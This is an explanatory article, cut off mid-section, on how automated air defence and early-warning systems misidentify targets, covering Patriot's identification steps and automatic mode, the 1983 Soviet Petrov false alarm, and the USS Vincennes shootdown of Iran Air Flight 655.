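# Misidentification and friendly fire by automated air defences and autonomous weapons, 1983 to 2026

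## How do air defence systems decide what to shoot at?

Air defence systems find aircraft and missiles with radar and other sensors, sort the hostile ones from the rest, and guide weapons against them. Computers have done much of this work for decades. The American Patriot missile system, in service since 1984, can detect a target and launch a missile at it without anyone pressing a button.

These systems sometimes misidentify what they detect. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missile launches. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed a British jet and an American one. The Patriot incidents were friendly fire, or fratricide, which means an attack on one's own or allied forces.

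An engagement involves half a dozen steps, from the first radar echo to the explosion. Software does some of them and people do others, and a mistake can occur at any step. Suppose a fighter returning from a raid is descending towards its own air base, which is guarded by a Patriot battery, and its identification equipment has broken down without the pilot noticing.

### From echo to track

A Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and a truck-mounted control station where the crew works, according to the US Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*. The radar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes from an aircraft, which give its distance, bearing and height but little else. A typical radar pulse lasts about a microsecond, which makes it about 300 metres long. Conventional radar cannot easily resolve features much smaller than that, so an aircraft shows up as a blob, according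 to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), a report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress.

The US doctrine *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) describes a track as a digital representation of an object, created only after a machine process or a human operator has evaluated raw detections such as radar echoes. The track then gets a number and a label. Data links such as Link 16 pass it to other units, which together build a shared air picture.

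The UK Ministry of Defence's *Joint Air Defence* (2003) called for each aircraft to keep one track number for as long as anyone reports it. In practice, tracks break. Two aircraft that fly close together can merge into one echo. An aircraft that passes behind a mountain disappears from radar, and when an echo returns, the radar data no longer show which airfield it came from, even if someone watched the aircraft take off from a friendly runway that morning.

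### What is it, and whose is it?

The system then classifies the track, which means deciding what kind of object it is. Aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles fly differently, so software compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria. In 2003, Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, were broad enough to fit a British Tornado descending to land, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The imaginary fighter is also descending, so it could be misclassified in the same way.

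Identification means deciding whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The documents use these terms inconsistently, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff also use "classification" for the friend-or-foe label. According to British doctrine, there was no guaranteed method in 2003 of identifying an aircraft at the range at which electronic sensors detect it.

Commanders therefore combine partial evidence, which American doctrine divides into two sorts. Positive identification rests on a physical sign or message. A person sees the aircraft, the pilot gives an authenticated position report by radio, or the aircraft transmits its location over a data link. Radar can also help, because the spinning blades at the front of a jet engine slightly shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern characteristic of the engine. This identifies only the engine, and the Office of Technology Assessment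 pointed out that the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport use the same one.

Under procedural identification, an aircraft counts as friendly if it keeps to the prescribed routes, heights and times. If it breaks those rules and nobody has positively identified it, a crew may assume that it is hostile. A pilot who turns late or flies at the wrong height normally has other evidence that he is friendly, though he may have less of it than he thinks.

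Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, can also assign identities automatically. The Joint Chiefs accept that this saves work and time in a crowded sky, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, and an enemy passing as a friend.

### Identification friend or foe

The missing evidence in the fighter's case is a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. IFF dates from the Second World War, and its principle has changed little. An interrogator, usually linked to a radar, transmits a coded signal at 1,030 megahertz. A transponder on the aircraft replies at 1,090 megahertz, and the reply appears as a symbol on the radar display. The codes come in numbered modes, and the US Navy training chapter *Identification Equipment* explains the purposes of all but the newest.

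| Mode | What it is for | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General identification or mission code (32 possible codes) | Military |
| 2 | Code of one particular aircraft or ship (4,096 codes) | Military |
| 3, also called 3/A | Mainly air traffic control (4,096 codes) | Military and civil |
| C | Altitude, in steps of 100 feet | Military and civil |
| 4 | Encrypted check that the aircraft is friendly | Military |
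| 5 | Replacement for Mode 4, with stronger encryption and more data | Military |

In Modes 1, 2 and 3 the transponder sends back a number that somebody has set with switches. The format of the reply does not show which mode it belongs to, so the interrogator sorts replies by the mode it has just transmitted, and a filter has to remove stray replies triggered by other interrogators. In Mode 4 the interrogator sends its question in code, and the transponder's computer has to process it with the right key to produce the right reply.

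The Pentagon required all systems to convert from Mode 4, in use since the 1960s, to Mode 5 by 30 June 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Just Like Top Gun* (2020). Mode 5 adds a small random delay to each reply so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. It also has a last-chance function called "lethal interrogation". Just before firing, the shooter sends a special query that can draw a reply even from a transponder on standby.

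This function depends on how well it is installed. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, part of the fiscal year 2014 report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), describes a large trial off the US East Coast in June 2013. Both Patriot and Aegis needed to improve their use of lethal interrogation. Aegis could not take part at first because the published instructions for switching on its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems that obtained a Mode 5 identification could not pass it on directly over Link 16.

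A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy without the key cannot easily produce one. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence, because the aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner (which answers in Modes 3/A and C but has no equivalent of Mode 4), a friend whose transponder is broken or off, or an ally that never had the equipment. In 1993 the system that carries Mode 4 was not in wide use among America's allies, and in 2003 some British aircraft still lacked even the older, unencrypted sets. Identification can also fail because of the unit sending the query. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had not loaded the Mode 1 codes that every coalition aircraft was using, and the Tornado's IFF had a fault unknown to its crew.

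American manuals have differed on how to class an aircraft that does not reply. The Navy chapter has operators class it as "unknown" or "hostile". The Army's *FM 44-46*, a manual for crews with shoulder-fired missiles, is more careful. It classes an aircraft as "unknown" if the reply is wrong or missing, and as only a "possible friend" if the aircraft gives a correct Mode 3 reply.

Holding fire when an aircraft fails to reply to an identification query looks right, at least for the kind of war the United States has mostly fought since 1991. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that where American aircraft dominate the sky, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so a missing reply will probably not justify a shot. A defender facing waves of enemy bombers would have much more reason to treat a missing reply as a sign of an enemy.

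### Permission, launch and the last chance to stop

Even when a target has been labelled hostile, a crew may fire only when the rules of engagement allow it. American doctrine separates commit authority, which lets a unit get ready, for instance by tracking the target, from engagement authority, which lets it fire. A sector commander or someone higher normally keeps the power to authorise fire against enemy aircraft, but commanders may delegate it to the individual missile unit for ballistic missiles. Every unit commander also keeps the right of self-defence.

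The label from the classification step partly determines who decides whether to fire. If the software classes the imaginary fighter as an aircraft, the battery normally has to ask a headquarters, where somebody with a wider air picture may know that friendly aircraft are returning from a raid. If the software classes it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery's radar, the crew may be able to fire in self-defence without asking anyone. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case had that permission and about one minute to decide whether to fire.

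Tight firing rules can prevent nearly all friendly fire, but they can also weaken the defence against enemy aircraft. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had standing orders not to fire at aircraft. Ground-based defences shot down no friendly aircraft, although many strayed into the Army's air defence areas. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Patriot also contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft. This mattered little because Iraq's air force was weak.

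If the decision is to fire, the battery's computer sends a launch command to a launcher by fibre-optic cable or radio. The radar picks up the missile as it leaves and opens a two-way data link with it. In the older arrangement described in the Army's manual, the computer steers the missile towards the target, the missile's seeker finds the target, and a fuse sets off the warhead close to it. The newer PAC-3 missile hits the target directly.

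Until then an operator can still abort the missile in flight, but this is a limited safeguard. The fighter's track may not have changed since the launch, and the pilot may not know there is anything to report. To abort, the operator has to reject, within seconds, a label that everybody in the shelter has just acted on.

### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) arranges these steps as a cycle of four stages. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and other air defence systems for more than 35 years. In the "observe" stage, the radar detects and classifies an object, and people add information from other sources. In "orient", they assess whether the object is hostile and a valid target under the rules of engagement. "Decide" is the choice of whether to fire, and "act" covers the missile's flight and the chance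 to abort it.

Patriot has two operating modes, which differ in the operator's role in deciding to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the system does not fire until an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. An operator who does nothing, whether from confusion, overload or a reasonable wish to wait for more information, therefore prevents the shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode.

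Specialists describe the same contrast in terms of a control loop. People are "in the loop" when they keep selected key functions and make all or most of the decisions. They are "on the loop" when the system runs by itself and they set goals, monitor it and intervene, an arrangement also called supervisory control. Hawley treats these as regions on a continuum from manual control to full autonomy, and a crew's actual place on it may not match the official mode. Operators in semi-automatic mode who authorise whatever the screen recommends are only nominally in the loop. Automation bias is psychologists' term for relying on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

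An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was meant for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost any risk of error was tolerable. Patriot operates lower down, in a cluttered sky where it is much more likely to misclassify or misidentify objects. Hawley calls its algorithms "brittle" because they cope badly with anything unusual or ambiguous. The automatic mode also gives operators few points at which they can influence an attack in progress. Early studies in which Hawley took part found the mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and the Army's first instructions to crews ruled it out.

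### Why ballistic missiles change the calculation

Automatic fire came back into use because of ballistic missiles. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. According to Hawley, intercepting such a missile is too complex and too fast for a person to take direct part in each step.

A short-range ballistic missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second covers 100 kilometres in about 67 seconds, while an airliner at 250 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes. In those 67 seconds, the crew has to notice the missile's track, check it, get any permission it needs and leave time for its own missile to reach its target. If a dozen missiles arrive together, the crew has to do this for all of them at once. Hawley, who is wary of automatic fire, accepts that such a saturation attack clearly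 requires it.

Ballistic missiles also raise few friend-or-foe questions, because friendly aircraft do not fly ballistic paths. Once the software has classed a track as an incoming ballistic missile, waiting for a person to identify it gains little. Automatic fire therefore makes sense against real ballistic missiles, but it endangers anything the software mistakes for one. Patriot uses the same radar and crew against aircraft and missiles, so a friendly pilot's safety can depend on the classification step alone. Both times Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in 2003, the system had first labelled the aircraft as a missile.

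Designers and commanders also have to weigh the danger of holding fire. The Joint Chiefs describe a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with nuclear or chemical warheads, in which a commander may knowingly accept less reliable identification and more friendly fire so that no attacker gets through. That choice can be defensible, but it is much harder to defend when the enemy has few aircraft and the sky is full of friendly ones, which is one reason rare errors matter so much.

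### Four kinds of event

Failures of these systems fall into four groups, and the remedies differ. In a false alarm without a shot, the system reports an attack that is not happening and nobody fires, as in the Soviet case of 1983. In an attack on a friend, the weapon hits the forces it is there to protect. The main safeguards are IFF, shared air pictures and agreed flight routes. In an attack on a civilian aircraft, the safeguards are different because an airliner cannot send an encrypted reply. Its safety depends on its civil transponder code, its route and height, and whether the crew on the ground or at sea knows what civil traffic to expect. In a malfunction, a weapon fires although nobody meant it to. Better identification would not necessarily prevent this, because the fault may lie entirely in the launch.

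Shootdowns leave wreckage and bodies and usually lead to an inquiry, so they are better documented than false alarms that an operator catches in time, which may leave no record. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses in 1991, when Patriot's automatic mode had trouble classifying and identifying tracks, but none of them ended in a shootdown.

A mistaken shot is treated here as a failure of automation if automation shaped the warning, the classification or the firing. A shot fired manually by a Patriot crew still counts if the crew acted on a label that software had assigned. Cases in which a soldier misreads a silhouette and fires a shoulder-launched missile are included only for comparison. People have been making that mistake since the First World War, when air forces began to paint national markings on their aircraft because their own side kept shooting at them.

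## What happened in the Soviet false alarm of 1983?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at a Soviet control centre near Moscow reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. The computer controlled no weapons, so people well above Petrov would have had to decide on any retaliation.

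Documents on the case are scarce. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes the documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents as virtually nonexistent and relies mostly on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The account of what happened in the control room comes largely from Petrov, who did not speak about it for ten years.

### The Oko satellites

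Petrov's centre, Serpukhov-15, lay about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow and controlled the early-warning satellites known as Oko ("eye"). Infrared sensors on a satellite can detect a ballistic missile's hot exhaust almost as soon as it takes off, but ground radars cannot detect the warheads until they rise above the horizon. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), radars alone might have given Soviet leaders 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30.

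Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains how the satellites watched the American missile fields. Each satellite travelled between about 600 and 39,700 kilometres above the Earth on a stretched orbit, which it completed twice a day. Near the top of the orbit, it looked across the Arctic at a very shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space just beyond the edge of the Earth. It could do this for only about six hours a day, while it was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile.

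Round-the-clock coverage therefore took at least four satellites. The designers planned for up to nine, mainly so that several could watch the same area and sunlight would be less likely to blind them all at once. Podvig (2025) counts seven working satellites in September 1983, whereas Forden and colleagues count nine. Seven is more likely, because Podvig's launch history shows that the network did not reach nine until 1987.

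The shallow angle allowed a simpler sensor than those on American satellites, because the sensor looked at dark space, while the American ones looked down at the bright surface of the Earth. The angle also dimmed light reflected from clouds or snow, because that light had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere, which absorbed much of it.

The Soviet military formally accepted Oko for service in December 1982, nine months before the alarm, but its satellites often failed early and its software had faults. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. The early satellites also carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and these destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before the designers removed the charges in 1983.

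### The night of 25 to 26 September

Petrov described the alarm in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). A siren sounded and a red screen showed the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". A minute later it reported another launch, then three more, and the message changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Forden and colleagues also give a total of five launches, while Podvig writes only of "several".

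A computer analysed the satellites' sensor data to detect launches. Operators could also look at the satellite picture themselves, but this was an auxiliary channel, and Petrov recalled being instructed to rely on the computer. According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual check did not confirm a launch. Petrov then reported to the higher command centre that he considered the alarm false.

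Petrov made that judgement less than five minutes after the alert began, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, which draws on his interview with the journalist David Hoffman. He told the BBC that he was not sure until 23 minutes later, when no missile had arrived.

Accounts disagree about how far up the chain of command the alarm went. The BBC article's introduction says Petrov decided not to report the launches to his superiors, but later in the article he telephones army headquarters to report a malfunction. An unsigned list, *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, states that the false warning never reached the command posts the early-warning system was supposed to alert. Podvig concludes that the computer automatically sent the alarm up the chain and that the alarm apparently reached the General Staff. Forden and colleagues had earlier thought this possible because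 Petrov's account suggested that the General Staff was calling him for information.

Podvig's version relies on named sources and is consistent with what he reports about other alarms of the period. If it is right, Petrov could not have kept the alarm from his superiors and could only tell them what he thought of it.

### How sunlight could look like a missile

Forden and colleagues worked out where the satellite, the missile fields and the sun were when the alarm went off. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was high above northern Europe, where it was night, but Montana was still in daylight. A straight line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base, a large missile field in Montana, would have led directly to the sun.

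Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, so little of it reaches any one point. But near the autumn equinox, the sun could line up with the missile fields and the satellite so that clouds reflected its light like mirrors. If the clouds were high, there was also less air above them to absorb the light. The satellite system's design suppressed ordinary reflections but was vulnerable to this rare kind. As the angles changed, different clouds could have lit up one after another, which would explain why the computer reported several launches.

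The alignment can be calculated, but the clouds are partly conjecture, and Forden and colleagues call their explanation a guess. It agrees with the Soviet investigators, who reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting. RFE/RL likewise reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections failed. On this account, the sensor detected something real and the software misclassified it.

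In 1984 the Soviet Union began to keep an additional satellite in geostationary orbit, where it stays above one point on the equator and would see the missile fields from another direction. Forden and colleagues take this as some support for their explanation, because a reflection that dazzled one satellite should be invisible to the other. Podvig's 2002 history weakens that support by showing that the Soviet Union had registered the orbital position in 1981, for a later generation of satellites. The false alarm may have hastened the move, but it cannot have been the original reason for wanting a satellite there.

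### Why Petrov doubted the alarm

Petrov gave several reasons over the years, and only some of them were evidence about what was happening in Montana.

The most direct evidence came from the operators watching the satellite picture, who had seen no missiles, though this did not prove that there were none. Petrov also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. That gave him reason to doubt the computer, but it did not show whether this particular alarm was false.

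Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds, and he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five. This inference about American strategy would not have excluded an accidental or unauthorised launch. It also depended on luck. Forden points out in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the same reflection might have made the computer report hundreds of launches, and Petrov would have lost his main argument. Podvig adds the political inference that a surprise attack was unlikely without a preceding crisis, even in a tense year.

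Petrov also distrusted the alert because it seemed too good. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the computer confirmed it, and he doubted that a real launch could have passed them all under the circumstances. An officer with more faith in the computer could have taken the same result as evidence that the launch was real.

Physics Today also mentions that ground radar showed nothing unusual, but this can hardly have helped Petrov decide. By Forden and colleagues' figures, radar would have picked up the warheads roughly 15 minutes after launch, and he seems to have made up his mind within five. Clear radar screens could therefore only confirm his judgement later. The BBC article calls the people who saw no missiles "satellite radar operators", which may have added to the confusion.

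Petrov said he had been unsure, putting the odds at 50-50 in interviews with the BBC and, later, the Associated Press. The Los Angeles Times carried the second interview as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015).

### The Soviet inquiry

The military set up a high-level commission, which reported to the minister of defence. Its finding about the software is known only at second hand, and Podvig takes it from a 1993 article by Yu. V. Votintsev in a Russian military history journal. According to Podvig's post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a semi-official history mentions a "stern conversation" between the minister and the system's chief designer. It dates the episode to July 1983, which Podvig thinks may be an error.

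Petrov's superiors questioned him intensely and at first praised him. According to RFE/RL, he recalled that they promised him a reward, which never came. They later reprimanded him, according to the BBC for mistakes in the logbook, and moved him to another post. He retired early. Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat because they would otherwise have had to admit that the military had rushed a flawed system into service. The reported finding against the software suggests that the commission did not ultimately blame him for the alarm itself.

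### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

In the popular version of the story, Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer, prevented a nuclear war. The BBC article assumes that Soviet protocol required a nuclear response, and the political setting makes this easy to believe. The National Security Archive (2018), a research institute in Washington, published documents confirming that in 1983 senior Soviet figures feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of a NATO exercise.

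Podvig accepts Petrov's account of the night and admires what he did, but rejects the popular conclusion, which assumes that the Soviet Union was ready to launch its missiles as soon as it received a warning. According to Podvig, Soviet planners had considered this policy, called launch on warning, and decided against it because they expected enough of their missiles to survive an attack for them to retaliate afterwards. Geography was also a disadvantage, since they had no radars close to the United States. The satellites could have confirmed an attack independently, but could not have given the leaders more time to decide.

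In the procedure that Podvig describes, several steps separated Petrov's screen from a launch:

1. His centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Each could assess the alarm.
2. If the General Staff accepted it, the duty officer would set up a conference call with the country's political and military leaders.
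3. If the leaders agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
4. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. Only then could the leaders order a launch, and they could still decide not to.

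A false alarm could have led the Soviet Union to issue the preliminary command, but going further required explosions, which sunlight on clouds could not have produced. Podvig also finds no evidence that the General Staff was considering any action.

Other Soviet errors suggest that senior officers were used to doubting their equipment. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese attack for a visiting party official without telling superiors. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

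Podvig's reconstruction is somewhat uncertain because it depends partly on later testimony about a secret procedure, and in 2000 he and his co-authors still called the launch arrangements of 1983 unclear. Podvig (1994), in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, had described early-warning satellites as vital to launch on warning in both countries. In his later work, he distinguishes having the technical means to launch on warning from planning to do so, and gives specific reasons why Soviet leaders chose to wait. His reconstruction is better supported than the claim that protocol demanded immediate retaliation.

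Petrov's report helped his superiors reach the right conclusion, but it was probably not the only safeguard against war. He could not know how the leaders would react if he confirmed the attack. They might have issued the preliminary command, which would have been dangerous in itself at such a tense time.

### Similar alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1995

American warning systems had produced two serious false alarms shortly before. On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The National Security Archive quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later secretary of defence, which says that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead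 in half an hour. Forden reports that officers cancelled the alert within minutes, after finding no sign of missiles in the raw satellite data or on the radars. Somebody had loaded a training tape into the live warning computer.

On 3 June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. The displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and the numbers differed between command posts. Many officers took this less seriously than the 1979 alarm, but they again called a conference and checked the raw data. In both cases the sensors had worked properly and the error arose in the computers behind them, so checking the raw sensor data could reveal it. In 1983 the false signal came through the satellite itself, and the Soviet radars, which worked on a different physical principle, could not yet be used to check it.

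The alarm of 25 January 1995 began when a Russian early-warning radar detected a large research rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists had launched from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Forden writes that the rocket looked to the radar crew like a missile from an American submarine, and that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable terminal that connects the president with the military command.

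Podvig doubts that anyone activated the terminals that day. No disinterested source with knowledge of the matter has confirmed it, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the device to Yeltsin the day after. No account describes the leaders issuing the preliminary command. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar crew. Norway has since changed its notification procedures.

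## Why did USS Vincennes shoot down Iran Air Flight 655?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an aircraft over the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Persian Gulf. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter about to attack. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The crew made this mistake even though the ship's computer tracked the airliner accurately, whereas in the Soviet alarm of 1983 an officer had corrected a computer's error.

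Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. His report forms the body of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which also contains comments by his superiors General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar measurements and many of the operators' button presses, but he did not have the airliner's flight recorders or wreckage. The Pentagon first published a censored version of the report and later released a fuller one, in which names and parts of the rules of engagement are still blacked out.

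The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's civil aviation agency, ran a second inquiry. Its Council lifted the restriction on the report in December 1988, according to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992). ICAO included Fogarty's report as an appendix to its own, so the two inquiries are not fully independent on what happened inside the ship.

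### Seven minutes

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. American warships were there to protect tankers, and in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had badly damaged the warship USS Stark. In late June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft shared with airliners. American commanders warned their crews to expect trouble around the 4 July holiday.

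On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a Vincennes helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed in on the boats and opened fire at 10:13 local time. Flight 655 took off four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, and headed almost straight for the two ships. The table follows Fogarty's reconstruction, in which some times are estimates. Distances are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres).

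| Local time | Distance and height recorded by the ship | What the crews did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Vincennes detects the aircraft as it leaves the runway |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | Vincennes sends its first challenge, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Vincennes sends its first challenge on the civil frequency; the supervisor announces a military transponder code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's two guns jams |
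| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Vincennes tells the task force commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles; he agrees but orders a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire and orders a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Another frigate, USS Sides, sends the last civil challenge; reports of a descent reach Rogers |
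| 10:24:05 | about 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missiles hit |

Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its working gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, the control room where Rogers sat.

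He also had reason not to wait much longer, because Iranian aircraft carried Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles and his own missiles became less likely to hit a target inside 10 miles.

### A military code from the airfield

Flight 655's transponder replied in Mode 3, which civil and military aircraft share, with the code 6760. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped for Mode 2, a military mode. Yet the identification supervisor on Vincennes saw a Mode 2 reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

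The ship had two ways of reading these replies. Its command computer queried aircraft automatically and matched each reply to a track, and for Flight 655 it recorded only Mode 3, code 6760. A separate device, the remote control indicator, showed replies from an area the operator selected, known as the range gate. Selecting a track put the gate over that aircraft, but the operator then had to move the gate by hand to keep it there as the aircraft flew on.

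According to Fogarty's analysis of the tapes, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner flew towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. Any military aircraft parked there could have replied to the ship's Mode 2 interrogation, and the indicator would have shown the reply as if it came from the airliner.

Signals from an aircraft on the ground would not normally carry that far across the sea, but that morning layers of air near the surface were trapping radio waves and bending them along the water, an effect called ducting. Fogarty suggested that the reply came from a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the airfield. Crist considered this plausible but noted that nobody could verify the source.

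The crew had a chance to catch the mistake. After the announcement went out on the ship's internal voice circuit, the tactical information coordinator, who passed reports on air contacts around the control room, checked the aircraft's transponder again and got only a Mode 3 reply. By then, an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on a large display. Several people also believed that the ship's signals intelligence section had independently reported an F-14. The section denied this, though Fogarty thought it had probably raised the first alert.

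One officer did say "possible commercial aircraft" to Rogers, who raised his hand to show he had heard. The airline schedule was of little help because it showed Flight 655 leaving at 09:50, and the aircraft had appeared at 10:17.

Crowe argued that the false code was not critical because, without it, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He was right that a civil reply was weak evidence of a civilian aircraft, since Iranian military aircraft had used every mode and sometimes flew along airline routes. But the Vincennes crew also told the task force commander that they were tracking an F-14. He had no working data link to check this, and he gave the identification as one of his reasons for agreeing to the attack.

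Crowe thought the track would have reverted to "unknown assumed enemy". Standing instructions in the Gulf required ships to give that label to every track that originated in Iran, including every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas. Crist ordered the instructions corrected.

### A climb reported as a descent

The ship's radar and the altitude reports from the airliner's transponder both show that Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. But shortly before he fired, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as an attacker might.

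The Aegis displays made the mistake harder to notice. Four large screens showed the position, course and speed of every track, but they could not show changes in altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small readout at each console, so an operator had to compare at least two readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Rogers had selected the gunboats on his own display and relied on what others told him about aircraft.

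The captain received correct reports of the airliner's distance and altitude until it was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending. He repeated this at every break on the voice circuit because he feared that the gun battle was distracting his superiors, and he was reportedly yelling towards the end. Three other crew members supported his account, but Crowe thought it unclear whether they had reached it independently.

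The reports went to the officer who advised Rogers on the air battle. According to Crist, a readout on that officer's console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The officer did not check it, and testified that he had no reason to doubt people he knew to be reliable.

Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may have read out only distances, which others took for heights, or may have confused the two numbers on his readout. This is plausible because the airliner was 12 miles away at 12,370 feet at the start of the last minute, so listeners could easily have mistaken a falling count of miles for a falling count of thousands of feet. The coordinator remembered the aircraft being 10 miles away at 10,000 feet when the ship fired its missiles, which was the right distance but almost 3,000 feet too low.

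Some testimony relied on faulty memory. The air control supervisor recalled that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty compared this with the tapes and found that the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missiles hit, while it was falling.

Fogarty also asked the Navy for medical advice, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain. He wrote, based on their conclusions, that stress and a fixation on the task may have played a major role. Once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he appeared to have distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The report calls this "scenario fulfillment".

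The phrase has become the inquiry's best-known finding, but the evidence for it is limited. The specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Fogarty had called in help because he could not explain why the witnesses and the tapes disagreed. Crowe wrote that the investigation had still not satisfactorily reconciled the testimony with the tapes.

### Did the crew look up the wrong aircraft?

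Rogers later gave a different explanation, which concerns the number that identified the track. Dotterway (1992) took it from a talk and several interviews for *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

Vincennes first gave the airliner the track number 4474. USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, reported it over the Link 11 data link as 4131. The Aegis computer merged the two tracks under 4131 without alerting the operators. This freed 4474, which another ship then gave to an American A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. A British warship, HMS Manchester, then passed the A-6's track into the network that Vincennes was using.

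Rogers said that when the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked what 4474 was doing. In his account, an operator typed the number on a keypad instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and therefore read out the height and speed of the A-6, which was descending and accelerating.

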